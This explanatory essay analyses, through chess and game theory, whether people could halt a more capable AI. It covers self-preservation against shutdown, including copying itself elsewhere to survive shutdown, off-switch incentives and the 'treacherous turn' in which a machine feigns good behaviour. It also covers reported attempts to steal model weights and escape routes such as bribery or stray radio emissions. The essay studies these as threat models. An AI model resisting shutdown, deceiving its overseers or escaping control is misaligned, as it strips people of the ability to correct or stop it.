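# Can the weaker side change the rules? Shutdown, law, destruction and refusal as responses to a more capable AI

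## Games with fixed rules and conflicts without them

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and the gap between machines and people has widened ever since. The technology news site TechSpot gives Stockfish, a leading chess program, a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest that Magnus Carlsen, by common opinion the best human player in history, ever reached. In the Elo system, where the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will share the points, a gap of 800 leaves the weaker player about one point from every hundred games. (Programs and people earn their ratings against separate pools of opponents, so the prediction is rough.)

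Some people who worry about artificial intelligence think a superhuman AI would beat us in a conflict the way a chess engine beats us at chess. Others find the comparison misleading because a chess player can also act outside the rules of the game, for example by unplugging the computer.

People make both remarks in earnest. In *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong takes Stockfish's dominance as grounds to expect that an AI with comparable dominance in nearly every field could take over the world. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked a visiting speaker, who tells the story in *Un-unpluggability*, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" In September 2026 Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quoted President Trump on what would happen to a robot he disliked: "We'll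 have a little gear. Boom." Axios disagreed, writing that "there's no single plug to pull" because strong AI systems run across many computers at once.

The machine in these exchanges is usually a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, or a rogue AI, which acts outside human control. A kill switch is any technical or legal means of halting such a system quickly. Both speakers accept that the machine plans better than people do. In that sense it is the stronger side and humanity the weaker, even if humanity owns all the power stations. The speakers disagree about what kind of contest the two sides are in.

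### What the rules of a game settle

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, describes a contest by its players, actions, payoffs and information. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) takes this list from the economist Eric Rasmusen. In chess, two players choose among legal moves, the payoffs are a win, a draw or a loss, and both players see the whole board. Kasparov wrote in Fortune (2017) that "strict rules and a clear goal" made chess ideal for early smart machines.

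Chess is a closed game because its rules fix who plays, which moves are legal and what counts as winning before play begins. In an open-ended conflict, no authority fixes the possible moves, so either side may act in ways the other did not anticipate. A rule-changing response alters who takes part, what they can do or what counts as winning, instead of improving play under the existing terms. A board-flipping response is a rule-changing response that ends the contest or destroys what it depends on.

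Arguments about AI often raise four responses, which alter different parts of the game. Cutting the power adds an action that the rules of chess don't include, and if it works, it also removes a player. Destroying the hardware removes the player for longer, but people lose whatever the machine was doing for them, so the payoffs change on both sides.

Passing a law works more indirectly, because it affects the machine only through people and firms that obey. It brings in new players, such as legislators, inspectors and judges. It narrows what companies may build or run, and fines and prison terms change what they gain by building a prohibited system. A duty to report dangerous behaviour changes what the players know.

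How much the weaker side achieves by refusing to play depends on whether the stronger side needs an opponent, a customer or a worker. A company earns nothing if its customers stay away, but a chess player who stays at home loses. Overturning the board "probably just counts as a forfeit", according to a comment on the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, unless the player can also overpower the opponent or the judges. Unlike a tournament, a war has no arbiter to decide the result when one side stops playing.

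### Unplugging the machine in three steps

A small example shows how unplugging the machine changes the game. The human scores −1 for a defeat, 0 if the contest stops without a result and +1 for a win, and the machine scores the reverse.

1. The human may only play legal chess moves. The machine is far better at chess, so every choice leads to −1. Careful thought delays the defeat and does not prevent it.
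2. Now add one move for the human, "switch off the machine". Playing on still yields −1 and switching off yields 0, so the human switches off. The machine's skill at chess has no bearing on the result.
3. Now add an earlier move for the machine, "run a copy elsewhere". If it stays where it is, the human will switch it off and it will get 0. If it copies itself first, the human can cut the power to one computer and the contest carries on from another, so the machine gets +1. It copies itself, and the human is back at −1 with a switch that works perfectly.

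Unplugging Stockfish would work, because the program can only choose chess moves and cannot copy itself to another machine. That contest therefore stops at step 2. Step 3 requires a machine that can represent the room, the switch and the network, and can act on them.

Copying can also fail. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth 1 to the machine. People detect every failed attempt and cut the power, which leaves the machine with 0. If it never makes an attempt, people leave it running, which it values at *w*, somewhere between 0 and 1. An attempt is worth *p* to the machine on average, so it copies itself only if *p* is greater than *w*. With *w* at 0.3, the machine would take an even chance of escape but not a one-in-five chance. Better security lowers *p*, and a machine that gets much of what it wants while under control has a higher *w*.

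The sequence could continue past step 3. People could add an earlier move, such as keeping the machine off any network, and the machine could look for a way around that. So changing the rules means moving to a larger game, with more moves and its own better and worse ways to play. Who benefits depends on three things. The first is who sees more of the larger game. At step 2 the human gains because the machine doesn't know that a switch exists. The second is who moves first, which reverses the outcome at step 3. The third is what each side has. A machine that knows all about copying but has no access to a second computer is still at step 2.

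*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a formal contest of this kind. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio talk imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments". A robot moves first and can act at once without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

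Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 6, because a rational human will allow the action in the good case and block it in the bad one. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, and its incentive to do so is 4, the difference between letting the human decide and acting at once.

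A robot's incentive to let a human switch it off shrinks as it grows more certain of what the human wants, and can turn negative if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even a cooperative robot may have reason to disable the switch when the human is perfectly rational but each of them sees only part of the situation.

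All of this concerns a robot that shares the human's aims, but in the three-step example the machine gains exactly what the human loses, so it has no reason to wait for permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off a system that takes its own objective for granted "may be no easier than, say, beating AlphaGo at Go", the board game at which that program defeated the leading human players.

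### Players who see different games

The example assumed that somebody could write down the whole game, including the copying move, which real opponents usually cannot do. The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory, by supposing that players know all the possibilities, had eliminated "surprise, the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes this complaint and tries to answer it. He is one of several theorists who have built models in which players have different understandings of the game.

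An early model of this kind is the hypergame, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977. A hypergame is a collection of games, one for each player, each containing the players, actions and preferences as that player perceives them. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. When both players know all three moves, the best policy is to play each a third of the time, and neither comes out ahead on average. Suppose the second player does not know Scissors exists. Between Rock and Paper, Paper never loses, so a second player who reasons correctly chooses Paper, and the first player wins every time with Scissors. Bennett called such an outcome strategic surprise, and he and Malcolm Dando used hypergames to analyse the fall of France in 1940.

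*Hypergames 101*, an introduction on LessWrong, adds that a hypergame becomes an ordinary game once every player knows all the choices and payoffs, and that this is much harder to achieve in a conflict, where opponents have reason to hide what they can do.

A player may also suspect that the opponent has a move the player cannot name. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent this by adding a "virtual" move to the player's picture of the game, along with the player's guess at how things would stand after it. Chess programs similarly stop searching at a certain depth and estimate the value of the position they have reached. In war, a side that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon may make peace overtures without ever learning what the weapon is. Much of the argument over unplugging an AI is about a move of this kind. Two people can agree that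 neither knows how a machine would get round the switch, and still disagree about how likely it is to find a way and how bad the result would be.

Experience can replace the guess with knowledge, but only after the event. In Schipper's simplest example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to a worker, and she knows of two things the worker might do with it. She delegates, and the worker does a third thing she had not conceived of, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. Next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls the first game "self-destroying" because playing it rationally overturns the understanding of the game on which that play was based. He distinguishes discovery, which adds possibilities, from learning, which rules them out. The employer benefits from her discovery because she gets to choose again. If people discovered that a machine could escape only when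 one first did, the discovery would help them only if they were still able to act on it.

### Rich domains

How much a player can overlook depends on the setting. Writers on AI safety call a setting a rich domain if its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for people to find the best ones, and if nothing known about how it works firmly rules out unexpected ones. Richness is a matter of degree and depends on who is searching.

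Tic-tac-toe is at the simple end of the scale. A person can learn to play it perfectly, and greater intelligence gives no advantage against that person because, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect opponent can only draw.

No one can search chess to the end, which is why engines find moves that surprise grandmasters. But its rules also limit what any player can do, however strong. For example, no one can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop. Chess therefore meets the first condition for a rich domain but falls well short of the second. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a dialogue set in a small-town chess club, makes a similar point. A visiting master tells a conceited amateur that the possibilities of chess are endless but "not as wide as the Earth", and that in this smaller universe one player can simply be better than another.

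The real world is the furthest from a game with fixed, known rules. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people of the eleventh century. They would understand cooling a house by running cool river water over a surface, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. Every chessboard and computer is also part of the real world. The perfect tic-tac-toe player draws only as long as its only moves are noughts and crosses, and somebody has to get its hardware and surroundings right to restrict it to those moves.

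A conflict without fixed rules does not automatically favour the machine, because it allows moves that the machine has not anticipated as well as moves that people have not. Someone who tries to pull the plug is counting on the machine not having anticipated it. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, argues that people in a real conflict can use every tool they have, including other AI systems, and that superior long-range planning gains little in a world too chaotic to predict. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues by contrast that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans and could be running on other computers before its operators knew anything was wrong.

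## The case that the weaker side can change the game

Most skeptics about an AI takeover accept that machines may come to plan better than people, but doubt that planning would be enough against opponents who own almost everything the machine would need. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this argument. The reviewer calls people who think superhuman AI is too far away to worry about "too complacent", but writes that the book's weakest claim is that such a machine would gain the power to kill everyone.

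Several writers supply parts of the argument, which runs as follows.

1. In a closed game such as chess, both players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the result.
2. Nobody dealt out the world equally. People already own the electricity, chips, money, courts and armies, and a rogue AI would start with almost nothing.
3. People may use any tool against the machine, including other AI systems.
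4. A plan that runs for years and depends on many people soon becomes impossible to predict, so extra planning skill brings diminishing returns.
5. The machine's edge is therefore greatest in short, well-defined tasks and least in a long struggle for control, where people can use what they own to change the terms.

### Positions that no player can win

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, uses games to argue that resources can outweigh skill. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do. The best chess players in the world could at most hope for a draw against it. But if the machine started with only its king and pawns, he argues, even a player as unpractised as himself would beat it by trading piece for piece.

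His next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Hoel thinks a thirty-second head start would probably let great human players beat the machine consistently. The machine may think a hundred times faster than they do, but the game runs at the same speed for both sides.

In Hoel's last game, Conquer the World, a lone agent must subdue every nation without dying. He compares this to a StarCraft match in which the machine starts with a single drone and humanity's bases cover the map. He concludes that no strategy wins consistently and that a machine with any intelligence would know this.

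People can check the first two examples by playing engines at a handicap, but it is harder to test whether they carry over to the real world. In chess and StarCraft, one player controls every piece on the human side, and none of them would trade with the machine. Humanity is not united in this way, and companies give AI systems accounts, tools and money because it is profitable. One of Hoel's readers answered that people may simply hand over the decisions, after which "we'll be the ones in the Kobayashi Maru", the unwinnable training exercise in *Star Trek* from which Hoel takes his theme. Hoel's handicap describes a starting position, which can change during play. Even in his chess example, an engine's pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, so the human has to use the lead before that happens.

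Another reader noticed how much the claim depends on the word "consistently". Some individuals have been in a position to conquer the world, though Genghis Khan and Alexander began with vast resources. A strategy that succeeds one time in twenty does not win consistently, but few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of permanent loss. The same reader doubts that a machine would try to rule everyone, because finding a safe niche is much easier.

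Resources matter so much partly because they contain the results of other people's thinking. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what earlier people worked out, and from the banks and communications that let him use it. A machine cleverer than Bob would need similar access, and people can deny it that access because they decide whether an AI may earn wages, own property or vote.

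Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that recruiting John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, did not make it quick. The Understanding AI reviewer points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but political power stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman.

Grace accepts that the argument has limits. She writes that machines that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that machines as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. So the number of copies, and whose purposes they serve, may matter more than how clever each one is.

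### People with tools against a machine with plans

Barak and Edelman (2022) sort both machines and jobs by whether their goals are short-term or long-term, to work out what people could do with AI on their own side. A short-term goal yields something that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as running a company, leading a country or taking over the world, calls for a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out.

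They accept for the sake of argument that there will be powerful AIs with long-term goals. But loss of control, they argue, also requires that only such AIs be powerful in several key domains, so that anyone who stuck to short-term AI would fall badly behind. They dispute this, and argue that a rogue AI would have to beat a future humanity equipped with short-term AI, not humanity as it is today.

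Barak and Edelman imagine two rival firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The human can ask an adviser to justify a proposal in measurable terms, for example selling at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive's strategy might have no such justification, just as the only explanation of a queen sacrifice in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The AI firm's board would have to trust the strategy until the benefits arrived, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would.

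The history of chess is less encouraging for the human executive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the jump in engine strength that came with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They presume that the human on such a team would now be superfluous. Outside chess, people still contribute money, legal authority and physical access, but these come from ownership and don't show that human judgement improves an AI's plans.

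The Understanding AI reviewer argues that anyone can avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a copy and playing its moves, which gives an even chance of winning. Similarly, the best AI would face humanity advised by the second-best AI. The reviewer expects rival laboratories to catch up with a leader within a few months, and thinks people will probably still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals.

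Elo ratings give an idea of how much the gap between the best and the second-best matters. A player who follows an adviser rated 100 points below the opponent can expect to score about 36 out of 100, falling to 24 with a gap of 200 points and 9 with a gap of 400. Greater resources might make up the difference if the advice is honest. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post, imagines a machine that secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, so that people who believe they are consulting several advisers hear from only one.

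### How far ahead skill can see

Barak and Edelman expect little from a long-term AI mainly because events become too hard to forecast far ahead. Complex weather models beat simple ones over short periods, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends, until they do no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in politics and business, where outcomes depend on large numbers of hard-to-predict people. Skill helps most on questions of moderate difficulty, which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls the Goldilocks zone.

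For evidence about people, they use Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. For several occupations, the table shows the average score, how many standard deviations it is above the average for all the men, and average annual earnings.

| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
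| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

The politicians and executives, who make the longest-term decisions, score lower on average than all the other professions but earn more. Even the heads of the largest firms average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which about one man in five exceeds. Barak and Edelman argue that if rapid information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top thousandth, about three standard deviations above the mean.

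The figures show who gets these jobs, but not how well people of different ability do them. Executives' scores also rise with firm size, as one would expect if ability helped in the larger jobs. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that firms would do better with cleverer bosses, given how much firms already pay the ones they have.

A more general reply is that humans span a narrow range of ability. The highest and lowest averages in the table are 0.8 standard deviations apart, and a pattern across so small a range is weak evidence about a machine far outside it. Grace anticipates and rejects this reply. She estimates that about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human chess players from the worst, while random and amateur play are between 400 and 2,800 points apart. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

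Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, draws the opposite lesson from chess, because programs went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He gives a 50% chance that AI will go from human-range ability to surpassing the top geniuses in less than four years. Grace and Alexander are measuring different periods of AI progress, and the history of chess can support both views.

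The width of the human range does not show how much a superhuman planner would gain, because that also depends on how much room for improvement the task has, which Grace calls headroom. Long-range weather forecasting may have almost none. She guesses that there is a lot in the domains that matter, and thinks contests are likely to have it, since being better than an opponent remains an advantage for as long as the opponent keeps competing.

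A planner also doesn't have to predict everything. One of Hoel's readers points out that a plan that works in any weather doesn't require a forecast, and that simple nudges can steer a system too chaotic to predict. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay similarly objected that the machine needs to find only one long-term plan that works, so skeptics would have to rule out every such plan.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus gives a reason to think such plans are rare. A machine without a body has to work through people, and people are the greatest source of what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the resistance that plans meet in the real world. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the invasion of Ukraine largely in secret, relied on informants and spies who told him what he wanted to hear, and badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight.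 Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the software that managed them into raising fares.

Elkus concedes that none of this decisively rules out a takeover, and one of his examples also counts against the skeptics. Health officials, despite their vast collective knowledge, failed to get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. A scheming machine might meet the same stubbornness, but so might a government that asked the public to give up a machine.

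### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman's view of AI capability is now dated. They wrote when the leading examples were GPT-3, which generated text, and DALL-E, which generated pictures. By their account, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They also suggested that long tasks might stay out of reach, because if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

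With a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step, a system gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises its chance of getting through 1,000 steps to 37 per cent. The obstacle therefore shrinks as systems make fewer mistakes.

Later measurements are mixed. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is a talk to the International Conference on Machine Learning by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who does not expect AI to escape human control. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 per cent may succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times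 in ten, and standard tests do not distinguish the two. A long plan with many dependent steps needs the first kind of agent. For now, the gap between accuracy and reliability supports Barak and Edelman's argument, although it reflects the faults of present machines and not a limit on prediction.

Even large gains on longer software tasks would not refute their central claim, because a program that passes its tests counts as a short-term product under their definition, however long it takes to write. A machine that ran a company for years better than people with AI advisers would be evidence against the claim. It is unclear whether Barak still holds this view, but in May 2026 the essay had no note revising it.

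### "Just turn it off"

A skeptical essay from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, answers the most famous story of runaway AI in one parenthetical sentence: "If you notice an AI manufacturing paper clips, pull the plug, please." The writer is more concerned that AI lets people do things in greater volume and at greater speed than ever before. A system working at that scale would be much harder to stop by pulling a single plug.

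*Stuxnet, not Skynet* names the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics writer Noah Smith as people who find it inconceivable that a hostile AI could end the human race. It sums up their objection as "Just turn the computer off, bro". This may be unfair to Aaronson. A commenter pointed out that he had asked how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in particular would kill everyone, not what a vastly superhuman machine could do.

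Another commenter argued more carefully that people could regulate the robot factories, drones and virus laboratories that the machine in the post uses to destroy humanity, instead of regulating intelligence itself. As long as people controlled that equipment, the machine could not carry out the destruction the post describes. The commenter allowed that a sufficiently persuasive machine might talk its way past those controls, but denied that a machine smarter than people would necessarily be that persuasive.

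### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this idea into the fullest recent statement of the skeptics' case. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI like electricity, a technology that changes the world over decades as people adopt it. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. That gives companies, institutions and governments many points at which to intervene.

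This view differs from the takeover view on whether greater capability brings greater power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who expect superintelligence see a more capable model as more or less automatically a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years no matter how good the drug designer is.

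They conclude that people can control AI without alignment, that is, without first giving it the right goals. They say this doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine and stays in charge of it. He describes a race between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, and thinks the people can win if they work at it.

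Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions in the guide. They argue that, unlike in chess, heavy computation adds little to what a trained team with simple tools can achieve in forecasting elections and other political events. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such teams at forecasting, and they predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control because, to avoid being shut down, an AI would need to persuade only the few people who could switch it off.

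"AI as Normal Technology" favors changing the rules early and gradually over drastic interventions, which it warns would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). It recommends making society more resilient, meaning better able to deal with developments that nobody foresaw.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but calls the belief that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this shows AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better successor.

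### What people would have to do

If a machine turned against its owners, people could change the game only if they noticed, agreed on a response, acted in time and still controlled what the machine needed.

People who can't follow an AI's work will struggle to tell when to shut it down, so their ability to notice depends on how they use AI beforehand. Narayanan warns that people who treat agents as black boxes, as companies encourage them to do, gradually give up control. He also describes a spiral in which people delegate tasks they have not mastered and then lose what skill they had.

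Shutting down an AI system takes more agreement when it has more owners. A company can switch off its own system without asking anyone, but stopping one that many firms and governments run requires all of them to act, and each may gain by being the last to stop.

Narayanan expects institutions to take decades to adapt to AI. Alexander thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass the best humans before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Both could be right, in which case people would have to respond to superhuman AI with laws and habits that predate it.

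On ownership, the skeptics start from today's distribution of property and power. Narayanan says a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, whatever the machines' goals. He thinks politics can prevent it but does not promise that it will.

If each of these four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, there would be only a 41 per cent chance that all four held. In practice the conditions affect one another, and ownership can make up for weakness elsewhere. An owner whose machine runs in a single building can notice a problem late, consult nobody and still cut the power. Once the same system runs banks, hospitals and power stations, switching it off would interrupt all of them, even if the decision were prompt and unanimous.

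## The case that a better planner foresees the change

If a machine plans better than people do, it could work out what they would need in order to change the rules, and start taking that away long before anyone tried to shut the machine down.

This reply to the skeptics combines the claim that shutdown is such an obvious move that a better planner would prepare for it with the claim that a world without fixed rules offers new moves to both people and the machine. Someone could accept either claim without the other. They might think, for example, that a machine would anticipate being shut down but find few surprising weapons of its own.

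### An obvious move

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes that the most common reason AI researchers have given him for not worrying about superintelligent AI may be that "we can always just switch it off." He answers that a superintelligent machine "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it". Russell makes this argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

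Russell argues that staying on helps a machine with almost any objective people give it, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. He does not assume that the machine fears death. As a 2017 workshop slide of his put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This is also his answer to Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell thinks a machine that can plan will work out for itself that it has to keep running.

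The argument shows that such a machine has some reason to avoid shutdown, but not how strong that reason is. If the machine only has to fetch one cup of coffee and nobody is near the switch, disabling the switch gains it almost nothing and might bring people to investigate. The reason is much stronger for a machine whose objective takes decades and would alarm its owners if they understood it.

Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell compares switching off such a machine to beating AlphaGo, which nobody can do "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison assumes that the machine can resist being switched off as well as it can resist losing a game, which AlphaGo and Stockfish could not do.

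Yudkowsky and Soares expect the owners to make the AI's task easier. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that the strongest AIs run in corporate data centres, where shutting one down would also cut off the company's income from it. They say that companies had already caught AIs planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and each time found a reason to dismiss the incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. A more capable AI might succeed, and could then run in a rogue state's data centre or run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

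The companies' record up to the book's publication in 2025 does not show how they would respond to an escape that did visible harm. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that one machine become capable enough before its owners take the warnings seriously.

A machine wouldn't need superhuman foresight to expect these responses. Many science fiction stories show people trying to unplug dangerous computers, and companies train language models on a great deal of science fiction. The disagreement is over what a machine could do with that knowledge.

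### Good behaviour as a strategy

A machine that cannot yet stop people from switching it off can avoid giving them a reason to. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how this might happen. In his scenario, driverless cars crash less often as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and lets it out because it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent.

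Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn" in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals.

The AI doesn't have to be hostile at the start. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, says that an agent below a certain level of capability does best by trading and cooperating with others, and so may seem to care about them. Above that level, it can take what it wants by force. Its behavior can change because its options have changed, even if its goals stay the same.

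Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If people could still stop it, it hides the idea.

A comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* applies similar reasoning to handicaps, arguing that a clever player with few resources should make alliances, hide and gather strength in secret. A story in which such a machine goes openly to war with humanity therefore gives it a worse plan than a human would choose in its place. Hoel's unwinnable positions are then less reassuring, because a machine that recognised one could delay the match until its position improved.

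### New moves for the machine

The skeptics' favourite example is the chess player who reaches for the plug. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other things a player could do to win a real-world chess game. The mild ones include choosing a move likely to fool this opponent, annoying them, or offering them candy. The more serious ones include drugging or shooting the opponent, switching the pieces unseen, bribing the referees, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

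In the strangest idea, a machine makes badly designed circuits act as a radio, reaches the internet through a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter machine there. The smarter machine then makes it look as if the first one won. The last idea on the list is to get whatever the victory was supposed to bring by an entirely different route.

The related entry *Rich domain* ranks even real-world tic-tac-toe as a richer setting than chess or Go played as abstract games, because a real opponent may be tired, greedy or afraid.

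Most moves on Arbital's list need more than intelligence. Shooting someone takes a gun and a hand to fire it, bribery takes money, and switching pieces takes a body in the room. People have far more of all of these than any machine does. A program that can only send text could still fool or annoy an opponent, and if it got some money it could hire someone by email to do the rest. The smarter side therefore doesn't automatically get more of the new moves, although it does have an advantage in finding those, like the radio, that nobody thought to guard against.

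Arbital suggests that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot anticipate a superintelligence's strategies, unless it can do little more than report whether a mathematical statement has a proof. The figure is a cautious working rule, not a measured probability.

The notes on the same page also contain two points in the skeptics' favor. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but a machine that cannot control this effect cannot use it, so not every effect is a possible move. Designers might also restrict a machine's options so drastically that even a superhuman planner has few strategies, though they could rely on the restriction only if they knew that it held.

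### Predicting a defeat without predicting the moves

Skeptics often ask exactly how an AI would get around its off switch. People who worry about AI sometimes reply with a story about an amateur chess player who has found an opening that wins every game at his level. He believes it will beat Magnus Carlsen, but a friend tells him that Carlsen will almost certainly win.

The amateur asks what Carlsen could do. The friend suggests a move, and the amateur shows how he would counter it. The friend says Carlsen will then play something else, which neither of them can see. The amateur finds it suspiciously convenient that his friend can't name this move. The friend replies that they can't find it because neither of them plays as well as Carlsen.

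The friend is right, and Yudkowsky explains why in *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster when you cannot guess either player's next move. His answer is that you expect Kasparov to win, so a draw or a loss would count against the belief.

He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict the destination, only because he believes that his friend wants to get him there, knows the city and plans well enough to do it.

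The amateur's friend has good evidence for the equivalent beliefs about Carlsen, because Carlsen has spent his career playing rated games against rated opponents. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a young woman explains to the conceited amateur why ratings work. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. She adds that this is true but didn't have to be. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay likewise bases the prediction about Kasparov on his record against ordinary masters.

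No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and superhuman machines. A skeptic can even cast humanity as Carlsen, since people control almost the whole planet, and the machine as the newcomer with a clever opening. The story therefore doesn't establish which side is stronger in the contest that matters. It does show that someone with good evidence that one side is stronger in that contest doesn't also need to name the winning move.

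A forum contributor in *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* closes the gap by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. People who build a machine more intelligent than humanity have then given up control by definition. The disagreement is then about whether anyone will build such a machine. A machine might be far better than people at mathematics, programming and planning and still be unable to choose what happens when people oppose it.

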